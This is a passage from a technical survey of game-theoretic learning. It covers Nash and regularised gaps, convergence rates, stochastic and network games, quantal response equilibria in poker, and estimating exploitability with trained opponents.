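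Letting the players see each other's actions restores the $t^{-1/2}$ rate, because each can then estimate the whole payoff table. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a bound of order $m^2/\sqrt t$ for an algorithm that recomputes its strategies only about $\log t$ times. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* lowered this to $\sqrt{m/t}$, which matches the best possible rate even for a single player choosing among $m$ actions.

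In the table, "preset accuracy" means that the user fixes ε and tunes the algorithm to it before the run. The rates leave out constants and, in most rows, logarithmic factors.

| Feedback | Method | Measure | Strategies scored | Error after $t$ rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff vectors | Extragradient, fixed $\tau$ | NG$_\tau$ | Last | $(1-\eta\tau)^t$ |
| Payoff vectors | Extragradient, $\tau$ proportional to ε | NG | Last, preset accuracy | $1/t$ |
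| Payoff vectors | Playing the running average | NG | Last, every round | $(\log m)/t$ |
| Payoff vectors | Smoothed best response | NG | Last, preset accuracy | $t^{-1/2}$ |
| Own payoffs | Smoothed best response, fixed $\tau$ | NG$_\tau$ | Last | $1/t$ |
| Own payoffs | Smoothed best response, added exploration | NG | Last, preset accuracy | $t^{-1/8}$ |
| Own payoffs | Smoothed best response, reweighted estimates | NG | Last, preset accuracy | $t^{-1/(8+\nu)}$ |
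| Own payoffs | No-regret algorithms | NG | Average | $t^{-1/2}$ |
| Own payoffs | Mirror descent with log-barrier | NG | Last, every round | $t^{-1/4}$ |
| Own payoffs and opponent's actions | Exponential weights with adaptive averaging | NG | Last, every round | $\sqrt{m/t}$ |

Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$, 100 million at $t^{-1/4}$ and $10^{16}$ at $t^{-1/8}$. A $1/t$ rate for NG$_\tau$ and a $t^{-1/4}$ rate for NG can't be ranked, because the first doesn't account for the bias from regularisation.

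### Plotting both gaps

The following procedure works for any matrix game whose payoff table is available:

1. Save the current strategies and their running average at regular intervals, more densely early in the run.
2. Afterwards, compute NG and NG$_\tau$ for both, using one temperature throughout.
3. Plot the four curves on a logarithmic scale.
4. If payoffs are noisy, repeat the run with several random seeds and plot each run separately.

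The person running the experiment has to compute the gap from the payoff table, because the learners can't easily estimate it themselves. Hait and colleagues point out that estimating the gap of a pair of strategies requires playing other pairs, which may have much larger gaps. In their example, each player has three actions, and the pair in which both play their third action has a gap of only 2ε. Learning this requires sampling two other pairs of actions, each with a gap of 1+ε.

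The next table shows where the curves end up for four ways of learning the small game, all measured at $\tau=0.1$. The third produces the circling described in the first section, at a radius of 1/6.

| Learning rule | NG, last | NG$_\tau$, last | NG, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed best response, $\beta=0.02$ | 0.045 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Smoothed best response, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.13 to 0.25 | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.09 |
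| Gradient steps without regularisation | 0.17 to 0.47 | 0.10 to 0.36 | 0 |
| R-NaD | 0 | 0.011 | 0 |

In the first row, NG levels off above zero while NG$_\tau$ goes to zero, which is characteristic of smoothing bias. Halving the temperature and letting the players converge again can confirm this, because in this game the value at which NG levels off should roughly halve too.

If both curves level off above zero without a regular pattern, the cause is usually noise. With constant step sizes, Chen and colleagues' bound on NG$_\tau$ contains terms that don't shrink as the run gets longer. Smaller steps lower a plateau caused by noise, so a run with the step sizes halved will distinguish noise from bias.

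The second row shows cycling. Both gaps rise and fall together with a steady period because the step size is too large for the temperature. Reducing $\beta$ below 0.044 or raising $\tau$ stops the cycling, but raising $\tau$ also increases the bias. With exact payoff vectors, switching to an extragradient method is usually better than either. If $\tau$ decreases during a run while the step size stays fixed, the gaps may fall smoothly for a long time and then start to oscillate. Saving strategies at an interval close to a multiple of the cycle's period, 15 steps in this example, can hide the cycle, so it helps to save a few dozen consecutive steps as well.

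In the third row, only the average strategies have a low gap. The players keep circling, so the user has to store and play the average. Averaging is simple for a table of probabilities, but Fiegel and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to average strategies represented by neural networks. Averaging helps less for the cycling players in the second row. Their gap averages about 0.19 over the loop, and the averaged strategies still have a gap of 0.09.

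The average can also look worse than the last strategies because it still includes the early, bad ones, whose weight shrinks only as $1/t$. With a fast method such as extragradient, the average's curve therefore falls much more slowly than that of the last strategies. Starting the average halfway through the run removes most of this difference.

In the last row, NG$_\tau$ levels off above zero while NG goes to zero. This is not a problem, and it happens with any method that converges to a Nash equilibrium instead of the QRE, including log-barrier methods.

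Occasional spikes above an otherwise falling curve may be deliberate. One of Fiegel and colleagues' algorithms, tuned for the expected gap, plays an exploratory strategy in a fraction $t^{-1/3}$ of the rounds, which is 1% after a million rounds. Averaging the curve over many seeds would hide the spikes, but a user who stops the run at an arbitrary round still has a 1% chance of getting an exploratory strategy.

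## Measuring the gaps in games with states, hidden information or more players

Most games do not fit into a single payoff table, because play may move through many positions, involve private cards or include more than two players. The Nash gap means the same thing in all of these games, but the regularised gap is harder to extend to them. In some, it can reasonably be defined in several ways, and in others it is zero at more than one set of strategies.

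### Discounted payoffs

A stochastic game, or Markov game, is always in one of finitely many states. Each state has its own payoff table, and the actions chosen there also determine the probabilities of the next state. A strategy gives a distribution over actions for every state. Later payoffs count for less: a payoff $k$ rounds ahead has weight $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Let $U_i$ be player $i$'s expected discounted total, averaged over a fixed distribution of starting states. Chen and colleagues define the Nash gap as

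$$\mathrm{NG}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\sum_{i=1,2}\Big[\max_{\mu_i}U_i(\mu_i,\pi_{-i})-U_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\Big].$$

Each maximum is a one-player decision problem, because the opponent's strategy is held fixed. To solve it, we start with a value of 0 for every state, then repeatedly replace each state's value with the most the player could get there, counting the immediate payoff plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. Each pass multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. In a zero-sum game the players' current totals cancel, so NG is the sum of the two best-response totals.

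The gap now depends on the discount factor as well as the payoffs. If the small game repeats forever with $\gamma=0.9$, the coin-tossers' gap is 0.5 in every round, which gives a discounted total of 5. Multiplying NG by $1-\gamma$ converts it to a gap per round.

A gap computed from each state's payoff table alone is wrong because it ignores how actions affect later states. Suppose that in state A both players earn 0 whatever they do, but player 1's second action moves the game to state B, where player 1 earns 1 and player 2 loses 1 in every round forever. Using only the payoffs in state A, every strategy there has a gap of 0. But with $\gamma=0.9$, if player 1 starts in state A and always picks the first action, they give up 9 units of discounted payoff.

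NG also misses mistakes in states that no single player can reach by deviating, because such mistakes don't affect $U_i$. Taking the largest gap over all possible starting states reveals them.

### Two value estimates for one game

The classical method for solving a zero-sum stochastic game is minimax value iteration. It starts with an estimated value for each state and uses these estimates to define a matrix game at each state, called the stage game. Each payoff in the stage game is the immediate payoff plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. Solving the stage games gives new estimates, and repeating the process makes them converge to the true values.

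Chen and colleagues adapt this to players who see only the state and their own payoffs. In each state, the players run the softmax algorithm from the previous section on the stage game. After a set number of rounds, each player replaces the value of each state with their own estimate of what they earn there, and the players start learning again with the new stage games.

The difficulty arises because each player keeps a separate list of values. In a zero-sum game, the two players' values for a state should sum to zero, but independent estimates usually don't. Suppose they sum to 0.3 in state X and −0.3 in state Y. With $\gamma=0.9$, the two players' stage-game payoffs sum to 0.27 for a pair of actions that leads to X and −0.27 for a pair that leads to Y. The stage game is therefore not zero-sum, and the uniqueness condition for nearly zero-sum games guarantees a single QRE only if $\tau$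 is above 0.135.

The regularised gap of a stage game still tends to fall, but with an error term proportional to the square of this discrepancy divided by $\tau$. Each update of the values multiplies the discrepancy by at most $\gamma$ and adds an error from the players' payoff estimates, so it becomes small over time if those estimates are accurate.

Chen and colleagues combine these errors in one inequality:

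$$\mathrm{NG}\ \le\ \frac{4}{1-\gamma}\Big(2E_{\text{sum}}+E_v+G_\tau+2\tau\log m\Big).$$

$E_{\text{sum}}$ is the largest discrepancy between the players' values in any state. $E_v$ is the sum of the players' largest errors relative to the true values, and $G_\tau$ is the largest regularised gap of any stage game. The last term is the smoothing bias.

The bias also enters through $E_v$, because payoffs earned with softmax strategies affect the value estimates, which in turn affect the next stage games. In total, the bias contributes a term of order $\tau\log m/(1-\gamma)^2$, with large constants. If the small game repeats forever with $\gamma=0.9$ and the players reach the QRE at $\tau=0.1$, the true gap is ten times 0.045, or 0.45. The inequalities give an upper bound of 172, although no gap in this game can exceed 20.

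With a little uniform exploration added to the softmax, the algorithm brings the expected NG below ε in about $\varepsilon^{-8}$ rounds, the same exponent as for matrix games. But the bound also depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Working through its terms gives a factor of at least $(1-\gamma)^{-27}$, which is $10^{27}$ at $\gamma=0.9$. As in matrix games, the exponent isn't the best possible, because Zhang's $t^{-1/4}$ rate for games with states corresponds to $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rounds.

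The result also assumes that, under every pair of deterministic strategies, play can get from any state to any other and does not visit the states in a fixed cycle. The example with states A and B violates this assumption because play never leaves B. Even when the assumption holds, the bound depends on the smallest long-run share of time that play spends in any state under any strategies. If some strategies reach a state only after ten chance events in a row, each with probability 1/10, that share is at most about $10^{-10}$.

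### Whether to carry the entropy bonus forward

Defining a regularised gap for the whole game requires deciding whether the entropy bonus from later rounds counts towards the value of moving to a state, a choice that doesn't arise in matrix games. If the bonus counts, players seek out states with many actions. At $\tau=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, staying forever in a state with ten equally good actions is worth 2.3 units more than staying in one with a single action and the same payoff.

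If each player counts only their own later bonuses, the stage games are no longer zero-sum, because a state can give one player a large bonus without lowering the other's payoff. Subtracting the opponent's bonus from each player's payoff makes them zero-sum again. This subtraction doesn't affect play in a matrix game, where neither player controls the other's entropy, but it can in a game with states, because a player's actions affect which states the opponent will be in.

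With the subtraction, the regularised gap is zero at exactly one strategy profile, provided the gap covers every starting state. Changing the values of later states by at most $\delta$ changes the regularised value of any stage game by at most $\gamma\delta$. Only one list of values is therefore self-consistent, and each resulting stage game has one QRE.

Chen and colleagues instead leave the bonuses out of the values. This also gives a unique solution in a game with a fixed number of rounds, because the last round has one QRE, which determines the payoffs of the round before it, and so on back to the start. This argument doesn't apply to games with an infinite horizon, because they have no last round.

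### Network games that sum to zero

With more than two players, a zero-sum game can have more than one QRE. Suppose we add a third player to the coordination game with three QREs, and this player has only one action and a payoff equal to minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. The game is now zero-sum, but the regularised gap still has three zeros at low temperatures.

A network game rules this out by requiring payoffs to come from two-player games. Each player is a node in a graph, plays one such game with each neighbour, and uses the same strategy in all of them. The third player above doesn't fit, because that player's payoff depends jointly on what the other two do. The payoffs must sum to zero over the whole network, but the individual two-player games needn't be zero-sum.

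In these games the QRE is unique at every positive temperature. Let $B(\pi,\rho)$ be the total payoff of all players if each in turn used their strategy from $\pi$ against neighbours who used theirs from $\rho$. The zero-sum condition says that $B(\pi,\pi)=0$ for every $\pi$. It must hold for the mixture halfway between $\pi$ and $\rho$ too, and expanding that case gives

$$B(\pi,\rho)+B(\rho,\pi)=0 .$$

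Let $\pi$ and $\rho$ be two QREs. Repeating the two-player subtraction proof gives $B(\pi-\rho,\pi-\rho)$ on the right side, which equals $B(\pi,\pi)+B(\rho,\rho)-B(\pi,\rho)-B(\rho,\pi)$ and is therefore zero. All the KL divergences on the left must then be zero, so $\pi=\rho$.

*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, from September 2026, extends this to network games with states and a fixed number of rounds $H$. Only players connected to everyone else can influence the next state, and in each round only one of them, chosen at random, does. Under this restriction, the value of future play splits into pairwise terms, so every stage game is still a zero-sum network game with a unique QRE.

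The learning method is a form of optimistic multiplicative weights. With $N$ players and at most $A$ actions each, its final strategies are an ε-Nash equilibrium after about $N^2H^3\log A/\varepsilon$ iterations, up to logarithmic factors. The temperature is $\tau=\varepsilon/(2H\log A)$, which limits the bias to ε/2. The ε bound applies to each player's gain separately, so the sum over players can be as large as $N\varepsilon$. The players must know the payoffs and transition probabilities and see one another's strategies, so the result isn't comparable with Chen and colleagues' $\varepsilon^{-8}$.

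In experiments on ten random games with three players, five rounds, two states and two actions, lower temperatures led to smaller final gaps, but the gaps took longer to level off. At $\tau=0.001$ the runs lasted 20 million iterations. Even then the theorem's bound guarantees nothing, because it contains a factor of $(t+7)^{10}$ that the exponential decay has not yet overcome. The observed gaps had levelled off by that point, though, and the time they took grew roughly as one over the final gap, as the theorem predicts.

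### Stationary strategies with an infinite horizon

That result depends on the fixed number of rounds. In *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023) study the same kind of game with an infinite horizon. They consider stationary equilibria, where each player's strategy depends on the state but not on the round, and prove that even approximating one is PPAD-hard if the network contains a triangle or a path with three links. Researchers believe that no fast algorithm solves every problem in the class PPAD, and finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game is among the hardest problems in it.

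The proof again adds a player who pays the others. It starts with any two-player game with states in which the players alternate moves, and this game needn't be zero-sum. Only one player has a choice in each round, so both payoffs depend on a single action and can be split into payments between pairs of players. When player 1 moves, player 1 pays player 2 what player 2 should receive, and the third player reimburses player 1 and adds player 1's own payoff. All the payments sum to zero. Stationary equilibria of the original game are hard to find, so those of the new game are too.

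The only connected networks without a triangle or a three-link path are stars, where the only links are between one central player and each of the others. For stars, Park and colleagues prove that a version of fictitious play converges to a stationary Nash equilibrium. For other networks, they compute equilibria whose strategies change from round to round.

The hard part is finding an equilibrium rather than computing NG for a given set of strategies. In a small network game with an infinite horizon, NG is still easy to compute because finding each player's best response is a single-player problem.

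### Whole plans and single decisions

In poker, a player knows their own cards and the betting so far, which together form an information state. A strategy gives a distribution over actions at each information state, and NG is again the sum of what each player could gain by changing strategy. The regularised gap has two common versions, which define a choice differently.

One version treats a complete plan as a single action. In Kuhn poker, player 1 has three options for each card: bet, check and then fold to a bet, or check and then call. With three cards, that makes 27 complete plans. Listing both players' plans turns the game into an ordinary zero-sum matrix game, so it has exactly one QRE at each temperature.

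The other version is the agent QRE, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1998. It applies the softmax separately at each information state, to the expected payoffs of the actions available there. These expected payoffs include the effect of the player's own imperfect choices later. The two versions can give very different strategies. Suppose a player can stop, or continue and then choose among ten actions, and every outcome pays 0. The eleven plans have equal payoffs, so in the QRE the player continues with probability 10/11. In the agent QRE, stopping and continuing both have an expected payoff of 0, so the player continues with probability 1/2.

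This is the same choice as in games with states. Counting later entropy makes continuing worth $\tau\log10$, so a softmax over 0 and $\tau\log10$ with temperature $\tau$ gives continuing a probability of exactly 10/11. With dilated entropy, the same idea can be used to compute the QRE over plans without listing the plans. Dilated entropy sums the entropies at all of a player's information states, weighting each by the probability that the player's own choices lead there.

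The proof of uniqueness doesn't carry over to the agent QRE, because improving a player's options can lower that player's expected payoff. At $\tau=0.1$, suppose that one action has a payoff of 0 and ten others have payoffs of −0.4. The softmax policy then has an expected payoff of −0.062. If the payoffs of the ten bad actions rise to −0.2, the player chooses them much more often and the expected payoff falls to −0.115. An opponent who raises the payoffs of bad actions can therefore make the player less likely to enter that part of the game, which reduces how much the opponent loses by raising them. With enough bad actions, this feedback can give a two-player zero-sum game several agent QREs.

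### What magnetic mirror descent converges to

Magnetic mirror descent can target either version. At each step it chooses the strategy that maximises expected payoff minus two penalties: $\tau$ times the KL divergence to a fixed reference strategy, called the magnet, and $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence to the current strategy. With a uniform magnet, the update is

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a)\ \propto\ \Big[\pi_i(a)\,e^{\eta q_i(a)}\Big]^{1/(1+\eta\tau)} .$$

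*A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* proves that in a zero-sum matrix game, each step of magnetic mirror descent multiplies the KL divergence from the QRE to the players' strategies by at most $1/(1+\eta\tau)$. For payoffs between −1 and 1, the step size $\eta$ can be at most $\tau$, so the guaranteed reduction per step is at most about 1% at $\tau=0.1$ and 0.01% at $\tau=0.01$. The predictive extragradient method guarantees 0.5% at $\tau=0.01$, but magnetic mirror descent is simpler because it needs only one update and one set of payoff vectors per step.

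The proof also covers games with hidden information if the algorithm works with probabilities of whole sequences of actions and measures distance with dilated entropy. Under these conditions, it converges to the unique QRE over plans. Most practical learning programs update each information state separately. If the algorithm is simplified in this way and uses a uniform magnet, any strategy pair it leaves unchanged is an agent QRE. The paper has no proof that the simplified algorithm reaches an agent QRE, but it did in tests on four small games, including Kuhn poker and Leduc poker.

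Reference solutions for the QRE over plans were difficult to compute with Gambit in the two largest of these games. The experimenters plotted the regularised gap instead of the distance to the QRE, because computing the gap requires only best responses in the regularised game.

When they lowered the temperature during the run or let the magnet follow the current strategy, the updates at separate information states approached a Nash equilibrium about as fast as CFR but more slowly than CFR+. In Leduc poker the algorithm reached an exploitability of 0.08 in under 1,000 iterations, compared with 200,000 for the method of Perolat and colleagues.

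*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gives the first proof that a policy-gradient method converges in such games. The method converges to a regularised equilibrium in the best iterate, meaning that some strategy produced during the run is close to the equilibrium, but not necessarily the last one. A user therefore has to save strategies during the run and compute the gap for each to decide which to keep.

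### General-sum games and very high temperatures

In a game that is neither zero-sum nor a zero-sum network game, a regularised gap of zero shows only that the players are at some QRE. Two runs can both reach a gap of zero but give the players very different payoffs, as in the matching game, so the results should include the payoffs as well as the gap.

A high enough temperature removes the ambiguity. For three players with 3, 4 and 5 actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, Sun and colleagues' guarantee for independent natural policy gradient requires $\tau$ to exceed 24, twice the total number of actions. In their experiment with random payoffs for three such players, $\tau\approx0.1$ was enough.

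Most of this difference comes from the proof, which bounds the total change in a strategy by its number of actions times the largest change in any one probability. However many actions there are, the total change in a softmax is at most the largest change in the payoffs divided by $\tau$. With this bound, the algorithm converges by the same argument for $N$ players whenever $\tau$ exceeds $(N-1)/2$, with a step size of at most $1/\tau$. The temperature threshold for the three players falls from 24 to 1. For two players it is 1/2, and no general condition can be lower, because the matching game has three QREs at any temperature below that.

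Even at this improved threshold, a softmax policy loses a lot of accuracy. If a player has five actions, one with payoff 1 and the others with payoff 0, the policy's expected payoff at $\tau=24$ is 0.207, barely more than the 0.2 from choosing at random. It rises to 0.405 at $\tau=1$ and 0.9998 at $\tau=0.1$. Useful temperatures are therefore usually in the range where convergence depends on the particular game, and the only way to find out whether the algorithm converges is to run it from several starting points and compare the results.

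### When no one can compute the best response

Computing the exact gap requires finding a best response, and in a game with hidden information this means going through every decision point. This is barely feasible for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points, and impossible for the no-limit game. Timbers and colleagues instead get a lower bound on the gap by training an opponent that uses a neural network to guide a tree search. In games with hidden information, the search samples the cards the agent might hold, with the correct probabilities given the agent's strategy.

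The bound's distance below the true value varies a great deal. In Leduc poker, the neural-network version found 86% of NashConv for a random agent and 93% for a trained one. Timbers and colleagues also tested three simple strategies in no-limit hold'em with a reduced set of bets, where they could calculate the exact values. The table shows NashConv in big blinds per game. Local best response is an older poker method that looks a short way ahead and assumes both players will only call after that.

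| Strategy tested | Exact | Trained opponent | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Uniformly random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each method misses about a third of the gap in one case. Since both give lower bounds, the larger of the two is the better estimate. But we can't conclude from lower bounds alone that one agent is less exploitable than another. For example, a strategy with a true gap of 1.7 that the opponent exploits fully would look worse than always calling, whose true gap of 2.33 is underestimated.

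When a trained opponent fails to beat an agent, that is especially weak evidence that the agent is hard to exploit. In chess, the trained opponent beat an early version of an agent built like AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program, but not later versions. Timbers and colleagues think that the opponent never won a game against the later versions by chance and so had nothing to learn from. The agent was still far from perfect, since it lost to stronger settings of the chess program Stockfish.

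In Go, the trained opponent beat the agent by exploiting the scoring rules. It kept playing until the board was almost full, and the agent then passed in a position it judged to be won. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the agent the win, but the computer rules counted them. The gap was real under that program's rules, but it was weak evidence of how the agent would do against people.

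Training an opponent also takes a lot of computation. For a strategy in Leduc poker, the exact calculation takes 30 microseconds, while training an opponent takes 150 seconds. For chess and Go, each evaluation used 68 of Google's TPU chips for a day.

### Exact gaps in larger games

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, extended exact calculation to five games with between 6 and 27 million information states. One is a version of liar's dice, and the other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a game about connecting opposite sides of a board) in which players can't see each other's moves. The program generates payoffs during the calculation instead of storing the whole table, and takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds per pair of strategies.

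They used it to compare seven learning algorithms. Three are general policy-gradient methods: PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent. The other four come from game theory. NFSP builds on fictitious play, PSRO on a growing collection of best responses, ESCHER on CFR, and R-NaD on a moving reference strategy. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each. They then reran the five best combinations with ten new seeds, so that a lucky seed in the first round couldn't decide the result. The experiment took 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each and more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

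The three policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall, with similar scores. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, PSRO did well only occasionally, and ESCHER was never competitive. R-NaD is designed to remove the smoothing bias, so its results suggest that other errors matter more at this length of training.

Rudolph and colleagues found that PPO and magnetic mirror descent performed about equally well, but in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, a trained opponent exploited PPO much more than magnetic mirror descent in two of the same games. The conflict probably comes from tuning rather than from the approximate score. The earlier paper tuned magnetic mirror descent and left PPO at its default settings, while Rudolph and colleagues tuned both and started PPO with the stronger entropy bonus that had worked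 for magnetic mirror descent.

Their comparison is limited because four of the five games are similar and they left many variants of each game-theoretic approach untested. Preliminary runs also suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving beyond 10 million steps, so the ranking could change with longer training, particularly for methods that start slowly.
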